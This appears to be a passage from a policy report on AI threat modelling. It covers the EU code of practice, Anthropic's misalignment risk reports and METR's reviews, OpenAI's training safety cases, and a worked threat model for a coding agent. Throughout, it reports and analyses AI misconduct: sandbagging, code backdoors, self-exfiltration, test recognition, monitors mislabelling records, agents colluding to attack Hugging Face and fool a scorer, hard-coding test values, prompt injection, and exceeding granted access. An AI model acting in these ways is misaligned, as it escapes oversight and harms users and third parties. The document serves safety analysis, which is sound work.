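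- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on a power grid.
- **Harmful manipulation:** somebody uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company then has to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power.

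To help companies work out where a risk could come from, the Code has three longer lists:

| List of possible sources | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do (capabilities) | 14 | Evading human oversight, planning far ahead, automating AI research |
| What the model tends to do (propensities) | 10 | Misalignment with human intent, colluding with other AI systems, inventing facts |
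| Conditions of use and other factors | 13 | Access to tools, the number of users, weak security at the company |

A company must base its analysis of sources on these 37 entries, but unlike a developer of self-driving vehicles under UL 4600, it doesn't have to write a verdict on each one. The lists are also explicitly incomplete.

Misalignment appears twice in the Code, as one of the prompts and as one of several possible causes in the definition of loss of control. Only the outcome in that definition is binding, which avoids much of the dispute about misalignment. Companies that disagree about whether models will ever pursue their own goals must still write scenarios for how people could lose control. A sceptical company can argue that the probability is very low, but it must do so in writing.

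The security rules are more specific. A company must protect an unreleased model from several kinds of attacker, one of which the Code describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros. Most of the AI standards avoid binding threat descriptions like this. The Code's definition of an insider threat also includes AI models themselves, so the company must take precautions, such as running a model in an isolated environment, to prevent it from copying its own parameters outside the company's systems.

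Companies can replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is a better rule than Principle 3 of the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, which allows an alternative only if the original technique is "not reasonably attainable".

### From a scenario to a decision

For each risk, the company writes scenarios, works out how they could come about, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Samwald and colleagues call the second step "risk modelling". They say many people call it threat modelling, but they avoid that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

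In this invented example, a company wants to release a model that argues unusually well, and the company is examining the risk of harmful manipulation.

1. **Scenario.** A foreign intelligence agency uses the model to chat with a million undecided voters before a close national election, while posing as their fellow citizens.
2. **Risk modelling.** Three things have to happen. The agency has to try, it has to evade the company's monitoring until the election, and the conversations have to change the result.
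3. **Evaluation and estimate.** The company studies past influence campaigns, has its staff try to evade the monitoring, and tests the model's persuasiveness in a controlled trial. It puts the probability of the three events in the coming year at 50%, 20% and 10%, each on the assumption that the previous ones have happened. The total is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%.
4. **Decision.** The company's rules allow the release of a model this persuasive only if the probability is below 2%, so the model seems to pass. But the Code requires a safety margin. Only the company's own staff have tested the monitoring, so the company assumes that a real agency would evade it 60% of the time. The probability is now 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 3%, which is too high.
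5. **Another round.** The company introduces identity checks for customers who send very large numbers of messages. It estimates, again with a margin, that the agency would now succeed 30% of the time. The probability falls to 1.5%, and the company releases the model.

The company must set its limits in advance in a document called a Safety and Security Framework. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. In the example, a tier could be defined by the share of people who change their minds in the trial. The company chooses the tiers, but the Code requires it to justify them.

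None of the three probabilities in the example is very reliable, and the last is close to a guess. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the decision depends on the monitoring, so a critic with evidence about the monitoring can see where it applies. However, the Code also accepts a purely qualitative estimate, such as "moderate". A company that wrote "moderate" could reach the same decision without anyone noticing how much the decision relied on one assumption.

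### What the Model Report must justify

Before releasing the model, the company writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must contain "a detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold and explain how the company decided to go ahead.

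The list of conditions is one of the Code's best ideas because it requires a company to state in advance what would prove it wrong. The company in the example might write that its conclusion would no longer hold if criminals start selling verified accounts in bulk, or if the company gives the model a realistic voice. If either happens, the company has to reassess the risk and update the report. If the company makes a change that undermines the justification, such as adding the voice, it has to finish the reassessment before customers get the new version.

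A serious incident involving another company's similar model can also be a reason to update the report. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, other signatories had reason to check whether their conclusions about loss of control still held. Even without such an incident, a company generally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months.

The report must include enough evidence for an outsider to examine the argument. The code of practice asks for all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, the assumptions about how people will use the model, and the limitations of the safety measures. The random samples make it harder for a company to show only the model's best behaviour, though five samples will rarely reveal something that happens once in 1,000 runs.

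The Code is less demanding about why a company chose one method over another:

| Decision | Where the company explains it |
|---|---|
| Replacing a listed security measure | Model Report |
| Using no independent external evaluator | Model Report |
| Choosing a particular external evaluator | Model Report |
| Treating the model as no riskier than an earlier one | Model Report |
| Relying on a particular state-of-the-art method or measure | The company's own records, which the AI Office can request |
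| Leaving out one of the Code's example safety measures, such as filtering the training data | No express duty to explain |

A company could leave the reasons in the fifth row scattered across emails and meeting notes until the AI Office asks for them, much as the reasons for QUIC's spin bit are scattered across drafts and mailing lists. The last row is a more serious gap. If a company didn't filter its training data, the AI Office can see that from its list of measures, but may not learn whether the company had a good reason or never considered filtering.

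The AI Office receives the full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Companies submit it through a European Commission platform that keeps it confidential. The public gets at most a summary, which the company has to publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove commercial secrets from the summary, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards.

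### How companies' own frameworks scored

Companies began publishing safety frameworks before the Code existed, after making commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organisation, graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

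Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a lot without developing new practices.

Of the 12 companies, only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or described how a harm could occur. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system breaks into a large company's well-protected network without human help. Even these two companies scored only 41% and 31% on risk modelling. None of the 12 published probabilities or severities for its scenarios, and none committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

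The Code requires signatories to estimate probability and severity and to include open-ended testing that could reveal unexpected behaviour. Their reports to the AI Office should therefore be better than the frameworks in the study, but the public can't easily check this. Meta, which published the most about its scenarios, hasn't signed the Code.

Cohere excluded risks from autonomous or self-replicating AI from its framework because, in its view, the studies of them lacked mature methods and often had no clear threat model. That is a reasonable criticism of some of the research. But Cohere has signed the Code, and if it releases a model with systemic risk, it will have to assess loss of control anyway. It could use the same criticism to explain why its estimate is uncertain, but not to justify leaving the risk out.

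The scores have several limitations:

- Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had promised, not what they did. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual accompanying document.
- The criteria are deliberately ambitious and differ from the Code's requirements, so a low score doesn't mean that a company is breaking the Code.
- SaferAI helped G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, to write the framework that came third with 24%. The study discloses this.
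- Frameworks change. Anthropic replaced the version in the study in February 2026.

Other graders reached different conclusions. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, whereas Google DeepMind's uses vaguer language. A company's rank therefore depends as much on what the graders chose to count as on its safety.

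### Do scenarios make companies comparable?

Christoph (2026) argued in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that structured documents make claims about risk easier to audit and to use in other countries. Regulators in Japan and Brussels could read the same report, as long as both understand how the company tested its model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also expected the Code to improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

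So far the Code has standardised the headings of companies' reports more than their contents. GovAI found that companies' evaluations of biological risks are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats. If one company reports a 1.5% chance of a manipulated election and another reports a "moderate" risk, readers can't tell from those results which model is more dangerous. Companies have also focused on the standard version of a model and covered other versions less consistently, such as those that only approved customers can use.

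A company also has an incentive to choose scenarios that its model can pass. In the example, it could have replaced the foreign intelligence agency with an amateur campaigner with one laptop. The monitoring would almost certainly catch him, and the estimate would fall far below 2%. Testing would also be easier, because the Code requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. The company only has to choose an "appropriate" number of scenarios with an "appropriate" level of detail, and both requirements are open to broad interpretation.

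Independent evaluators are the main check on this. The Code generally requires companies to involve them before release and to give others free access afterwards, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies normally can't delay publication of the post-release evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But a company can release a model without involving evaluators first if it finds nobody suitable, or if it shows that the model is no riskier than an earlier one. The earlier model may never have gone through the Code's process, because the company can use a model released before July 2025 for the comparison if it knows that model well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

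Critics also object that companies keep too much secret. This objection is strong for independent researchers, who may see only a summary with the important details removed. It is weaker for the AI Office, which sees the whole report and can test the model itself if it has enough staff. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups and researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify it. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, but they have to cover many models that change every few months.

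The AI Office has begun to reduce companies' discretion through guidance. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reported that in July 2026 the office told signatories they could rely on "marginal risk" only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. A company relies on marginal risk when it argues that its dangerous model adds little danger because competitors already sell similar ones. If every company argued this way, standards could fall without anyone deciding to lower them. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) added a detailed checklist for assigning responsibility for each part of risk management within a company.

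Similar guidance could cover the choice of scenarios. The AI Office could publish two or three scenarios for each of the four specified risks and ask every signatory to assess them alongside its own. This would not require a new code, because signatories already have to take information from the AI Office into account when they look for risks. If every company had to consider the same intelligence agency and the same close election, the AI Office would at least know where to ask questions when two estimates differed widely. It would have to replace the scenarios regularly, because companies would soon learn to prepare their models for those specific scenarios.

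## Company risk reports on misaligned models

Under the EU code, the public gets at most a summary of what companies tell the AI Office about loss of control. Since October 2025 Anthropic has published a much fuller argument about one part of that risk, the possibility that its Claude models contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic publishes this argument under its own policy, which it can change, and assigns the final rating itself. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a similar argument before they continue training their most advanced models.

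### Why misalignment strains a threat model

A threat model usually separates the system from whatever might harm it, but a misaligned model is both the system and the threat. It may also be part of the defence. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to search records of what other copies of Claude have done. If training gave all the copies the same fault, the search could fail because of the same misalignment it is meant to detect.

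People also disagree about what a model was trying to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. A model that noticed the systems were real and carried on anyway would be much more worrying than one that believed its instructions and thought it was attacking a practice target. A committee that had to record the cause of the threat would have to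 choose between these explanations, although better network isolation helps in both cases.

Testing is a further difficulty, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 real tasks, and its developer runs 3,000 tests. If the model behaves the same way in tests, the chance that the developer sees no failure at all is

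0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so a clean result is good evidence. If the model recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, only 150 tests tell the developer anything. The chance of a clean result is then

0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 86%

and the developer has learned almost nothing from 3,000 tests. Engineers who test brakes don't have this problem.

### The routes to harm

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first such report, describes itself as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. It is about 60 pages long and took six months and information from hundreds of people to produce, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

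Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. The pilot had nine pathways, most of which are steps towards a catastrophe:

| Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Deliberately do slightly worse work than it could across many safety projects |
| Targeted sabotage | Spoil a particular piece of safety research |
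| Code backdoors | Leave weaknesses in code that a later misaligned model could use |
| Poisoned training data | Influence how future models behave |
| Leaks | Harm its developer by giving away the developer's secrets |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself out of the company and operate on its own |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running on the company's computers without permission |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Interfere with their research |
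| Sabotage in governments | Distort important decisions |

Anthropic's evidence came from tests of the model's abilities, audits of its behaviour, monitoring data and experience with similar models. Anthropic (2025) concluded that this evidence gave strong reassurance about pathways to harm that require the model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, but less about harm from a single action.

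If a model has a 95% chance of getting through each step of a plan without a mistake that somebody notices, it has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of completing a 50-step plan. A bad recommendation to a minister may take only one step, in which case the chance is 95%. The reassurance from long plans also shrinks quickly as models improve. At 99% per step, the model completes the 50 steps about 61% of the time.

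Bowman explains that developers usually base a safety argument on one of three claims: the model can't cause harm, it isn't inclined to, or somebody would stop it. He concludes that this approach is inadequate for today's models, which can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them.

The list of pathways had shrunk to eight by February 2026, when Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4.6. The report covers only threats caused largely by the model's own actions and excludes those in which people intend the harm. Under version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect the same month, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have credible outsiders review them.

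### The eight claims of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several kinds of catastrophic risk. For misalignment, it makes eight claims that apply to all the pathways and then discusses the individual pathways in about two pages, whereas Anthropic previously argued mainly pathway by pathway.

The claims distinguish misalignment that Anthropic knows about from misalignment it may have missed. They also distinguish "pervasive" misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour across situations, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in some.

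| Claim | What Anthropic concludes |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely |
| 4 | The expected harm from unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment is low |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or unknown context-dependent misalignment |
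| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately is low |

The argument uses all three of Bowman's supports. Claim 1 is about ability, claims 2 to 4 are mostly about inclination, and claims 5 and 6 are about safeguards. Anthropic is most confident about claim 3 and least confident about claim 6, so the argument depends heavily on the models not being pervasively misaligned. Claim 6, on what would happen if they were, takes up less than a page, compared with about 12 pages for claim 3.

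Four lines of evidence support claim 3. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current ones each suggest that unknown pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and an examination of the actual training each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic says that the four lines of evidence together make it "very unlikely".

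The combined strength of the four lines of evidence depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 20% probability that the model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4, and each line of evidence is three times as probable if the model is fine as if it is misaligned. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 4 × 3⁴, or 1 to 324, a probability of 0.3%. If all four depend on the model not recognising tests, together they may be little stronger than one, which would leave the odds near 1 to 12 and the probability at nearly 8%. The true figure is presumably in between, because an alignment assessment largely depends on the model's behaviour in a test but a study of the training data doesn't. The assumption of independence was also the weakness in the calculation about the self-driving car that misses the same pedestrian in three images.

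Claim 7 answers Shostack's fourth question, whether the designers did a good job. Most threat models in earlier sections leave that question to a reviewer. A numbered claim is better because it gives critics something specific to dispute.

Anthropic also lists four limitations. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Under the EU code, companies are expected to describe similar conditions that would invalidate their justifications.

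### From "very low" to "low"

| Published | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

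In the April report, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't consider them a significant danger for a model of that ability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It also said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low.

More capable models arrived within months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report covers the period to 15 July and includes Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. This matters because several of the pathways run through the company's own research, where a model can do harm even if no customer uses it. The pilot left out two newer models that were already on sale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

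The two ratings don't measure exactly the same thing, because the earlier reports concerned "sabotage risk" and the August report concerns "misalignment in high-stakes settings". But the direction of the change is believable, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own products when it rates them itself.

### What the outside reviewers saw

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. It has never disputed Anthropic's conclusion that the overall risk was low, but it has repeatedly found parts of the supporting argument weaker than that conclusion.

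In its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) recorded a disagreement that slightly reduced its confidence. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. It recommended better incident tracking, more tests and filtering of training data. The reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. They expected this to be inadequate in future, because a developer could have gamed such a review if it wanted to.

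Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report and other materials. METR reviewed the report twice because Anthropic changed it between reviews (METR, 2026). The second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), found the evidence generally clear. But in the first, METR said several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments (METR, 2026). METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

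That reason later turned out to be weaker than it looked. In January 2026, before the release, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained access to a real system in one of the four security tests, and nobody, including the model's developer, noticed until August. METR's statement was about public use, so it was still accurate, but "no major incidents" can only mean none that anyone has noticed.

METR has also criticised Anthropic's argument about a related risk, the automation of AI research. Anthropic's February Risk Report used survey evidence for this argument. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR responded that its own research shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It added that AI could speed up research substantially, and contribute to the risk, long before research was fully automated.

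METR's two reviews of the August report had very different access:

- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change its conclusions. In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.
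- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

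The reviewers who had more data reached a more uncomfortable finding. The two reviews covered different subjects, so they can't prove that access made the difference, but they are a good reason to want the same access for reviewers of the misalignment argument. The veto is also a problem, even though Anthropic didn't use it, because readers know only about the reviews that a company with a veto has allowed to be published.

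### Testing one claim

Claim 5.1 is that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from misaligned models inside the company, as long as the threat is reversible and isn't diffuse sandbagging. The safeguards include automated monitoring after the fact, sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can act without affecting anything else), code reviews, and software that blocks some actions immediately.

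For the claim to be true, at least five things have to hold. Evidence that emerged after 15 July bears on most of them, and the remaining piece comes from simulations:

| Assumption | Evidence against it | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The monitors see what the models do | Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed a set of records | Strong, because it concerns Anthropic's own models |
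| Sandboxes work | Four tests ran with internet access by mistake | Strong, although one outside partner had built all four |
| A monitor can recognise harmful behaviour | OpenAI found failures in internal use that its tests hadn't captured | Moderate, because it concerns another company's models |
| An AI monitor reports honestly | Models have mislabelled records in simulations | Limited, because the situations were artificial |
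| Somebody responds in time | The incident from January came to light in August | Strong for tests, less so for everyday use |

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests. It discovered the missing set only while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, or about 2%, for Claude to read. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing of similar or worse severity. This restores some confidence in the first assumption, but the search relied on Claude reporting honestly on what it read, which is the fourth assumption.

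Lynch, Hughes and colleagues give a reason not to take this honesty for granted. In their high-stakes simulations, models acting as agents covertly changed code, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards. A human should therefore check a random sample of the records Claude cleared, though the simulations don't show that it mislabelled any of the 9.2 million.

The third assumption depends on how much of a model's thinking a monitor can follow, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that effective monitoring does too. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. If newer models write down less of what they intend, a monitor that worked well on an older model could work less well on them. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI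 has disclosed cases of models hiding mistakes from users but warned that the cases don't show how often this happens. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in new ways.

None of this refutes claim 5.1. The four incidents were not catastrophes, and the models were running without the usual security safeguards, as is standard in such tests. The word "likely" in the claim also allows for some failures. But the claim sounds more reassuring than it should to readers who imagine several independent layers of protection. In the January incident, the sandbox failed, and then the search for such failures missed it. Anthropic should lower its confidence in claim 5.1 until it can show what share of its models' activity the monitors cover.

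### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Two months after disclosing its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for results.) Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet be as rigorous as the aviation or nuclear power industries.

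The developer would have to cover three subjects, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes as alignment training, containment and monitoring. The developer should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track whether it recognises tests, and set limits at which such recognition blocks further progress. It should also attack its own sandboxes to find weaknesses and keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.

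The rules on who may object are more original. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a colleague from outside the training team writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the safety case and separately estimates the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem could undermine the safety case, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

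| | OpenAI's proposed safety case | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before a training run starts or continues | At intervals, for models that exist by a cut-off date |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning, not deployment | Mostly the use of models inside and outside the company |
| What the developer has to show | Training, containment and monitoring are good enough for this run | What the models could do, are inclined to do and would be able to get away with |
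| Who argues against it | A colleague, in the dissent report | METR, and Claude, which reviews the assessment |
| What outsiders see | Auditors get access; the public gets the findings of incident investigations | The public gets the argument, with redactions |

OpenAI's timing is better because a safety case for training can stop a run before the model becomes more capable, while a Risk Report can describe a danger that has been present inside the company for months. But the safety case is harder to make. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment in a given context, and before a training run nobody knows exactly what the system will be able to do. The developer would do well to make a new case at each large increase in ability rather than rely on one from the start of the run.

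Anthropic's reports are much more open to outside criticism. A dissent report could be excellent, but the colleague writing it knows that the training team's leaders may influence his career. 卜 reports that OpenAI would also hold senior leaders responsible for safety in their performance reviews, which should help a little.

OpenAI presented the guidelines as early thinking and invited comments. By November it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and before it moved from there to outside customers. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which lets OpenAI decide when the group does.

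### Is it worth publishing an argument you grade yourself?

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he had doubted the value of company risk reports but had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed many things it didn't have to, some of them alarming. One was that for 11 months its filters against help with biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats. He added that his good opinion depends on Anthropic not having quietly left out the worst.

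Publication has also improved the evidence. Anthropic found the fourth security incident because it was preparing records for an outside reviewer. The August argument consists of numbered claims, so critics can reject one without rejecting the rest.

Anthropic chooses the risk pathways, selects much of the evidence and decides what counts as "low" risk. It also revised its threshold for automated AI research between reports. The new threshold may well be better, but a company that sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met it needs a strict reviewer. METR can publish its disagreement, but unlike a vehicle approval authority, it can't keep a model off the market.

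The individual claims in a risk report deserve more attention than its overall rating. A rating of "low" is hard to disprove unless there is a catastrophe. The claim that monitors would catch a misaligned model is much easier to check, because every incident the monitors miss is evidence against it.

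## A worked threat model for an AI coding agent

A company that uses an AI agent to write code needs a much shorter document than a developer's risk report, because the document only has to cover one agent in one setting. In the example threat model below, the company, its agent and their test results are invented, but the evidence for each threat is real.

The example is non-normative. A standards body could publish something like it as an informative annex, alongside a binding duty to consider each entry.

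### The system and the limits of its authority

The company runs a website for booking hotels. Its coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. An engineer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug in the search page. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment on the company's servers, and then proposes a change, which an engineer reviews before it goes into the product. The agent handles about 2,000 tasks a month.

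The company keeps its code in a private repository, which contains the booking website, and a public one, which contains a calendar component that other companies also use. Anybody can report a fault in the calendar component, and the agent reads those reports.

| The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|
| Read both repositories and the public fault reports | Read customers' data |
| Edit the code and its tests | Put a change into the product without an engineer's approval |
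| Run commands in its container | Connect to any other system |
| Propose changes in either repository | Use any account except its own |

These are limits on what the agent is permitted to do. It may be technically able to do more, for example if the container has a flaw.

A fault in the agent's work could affect the engineers, the hotels, the guests who pay by card and the companies that use the calendar. It could also affect organisations with no connection to the company, if the agent escapes its container and reaches their systems.

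### Grading the evidence

Each entry has eight fields. Several, such as the harm and the assumptions, resemble fields in W3C's form. The main additions are a grade for the evidence and an event that should make the company revise the entry, because both the agents and the evidence about them change quickly.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Seen in use | It happened while people were relying on an agent for ordinary work |
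| Seen in tests | It happened during training or testing, although nobody had set out to produce it |
| Produced deliberately in experiments | Researchers built a situation, or trained a model, to bring it about |
| Argued only | Nobody has observed it, but there are reasons to expect it |

The grade measures how good the evidence is that agents behave this way at all, not how often they do or how bad the result would be. A threat with a low grade can still deserve more attention than one with a high grade if the harm is much worse.

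### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Much of the evidence comes from one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In it, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

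No human attacker was directing the agents. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the test. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use didn't let anyone in. They soon worked out the flags another way, but they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would reject a flag obtained improperly. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

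OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of misalignment behind the attack: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part.

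METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

### Instructions hidden in a file

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The agent reads text written by an outsider, such as a public fault report. |
| Behaviour | It follows an instruction in the text, for example to copy private code into a public proposal. |
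| Harm | Criminals can search the private code for weaknesses and use them to steal guests' card details. |
| Strength of evidence | Seen in tests |
| Assumptions | The agent can't reliably tell an engineer's instructions from other text. The attacker doesn't work for the company. |
| Signs to watch for | The agent opens private files that its task doesn't require. A public proposal contains text from the private code. |
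| Possible measures | Keep outsiders' text away from tasks that involve private code. Block public proposals from any task that has opened a private file. |
| Revise when | The agent gets a new source of text or a new way to send text out. |

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on GitHub that closely matches this entry. Injected instructions made an agent read private files and publish their contents. But the paper doesn't identify a victim, so the case alone doesn't justify the grade "seen in use".

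The "GO" message is the evidence for "seen in tests". Another agent wrote it, not a criminal, but the weakness was the same. The agent that received it treated text from a source with no authority as permission. Neither case shows how often such attacks succeed.

### Gaming the tests

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The agent has to make a test pass, and the task is very difficult or impossible. |
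| Behaviour | It makes the test pass without solving the problem. |
| Harm | The company releases a fault that it believes it has fixed. |
| Strength of evidence | Seen in tests |
| Assumptions | Engineers rely heavily on the tests. The tests cover only some of the ways guests use the website. |
| Signs to watch for | The agent edits a test that it was supposed to pass. Its code contains a value copied from a test. |
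| Possible measures | Keep some tests where the agent can't read them. Accept "this task is impossible" as a valid result. |
| Revise when | The agent does much better on visible tests than on hidden ones, or begins to write most of the tests itself. |

Suppose the website charges some guests twice. The test books three nights at 90 euros and expects a total of 270. An agent could fix the fault, or it could add a line that returns 270 for exactly that booking. The test passes either way, but in the second case other guests are still charged twice.

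Impossible tasks seem to make cheating much more likely. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. In a separate case, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a software package, but the agent instead copied the original through a flaw in the testing interface and received a high reward.

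These rates don't apply directly to a booking website. ExploitGym asks agents to break into things, and the agents behind most of the July activity used an unusually large amount of reasoning. But coding agents also get impossible tasks, for instance when an engineer writes a test with the wrong expected total.

The second event in the last row comes from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They point out that as an agent writes more of a company's code and tests, its habits become the standard by which people judge its later work. They derived this from published documents and haven't confirmed that it happens in practice.

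### Acting beyond granted authority

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The agent is stuck, and something that it has no permission to use would help. |
| Behaviour | It uses it anyway. For example, it finds a password in an old file and logs in to another system. |
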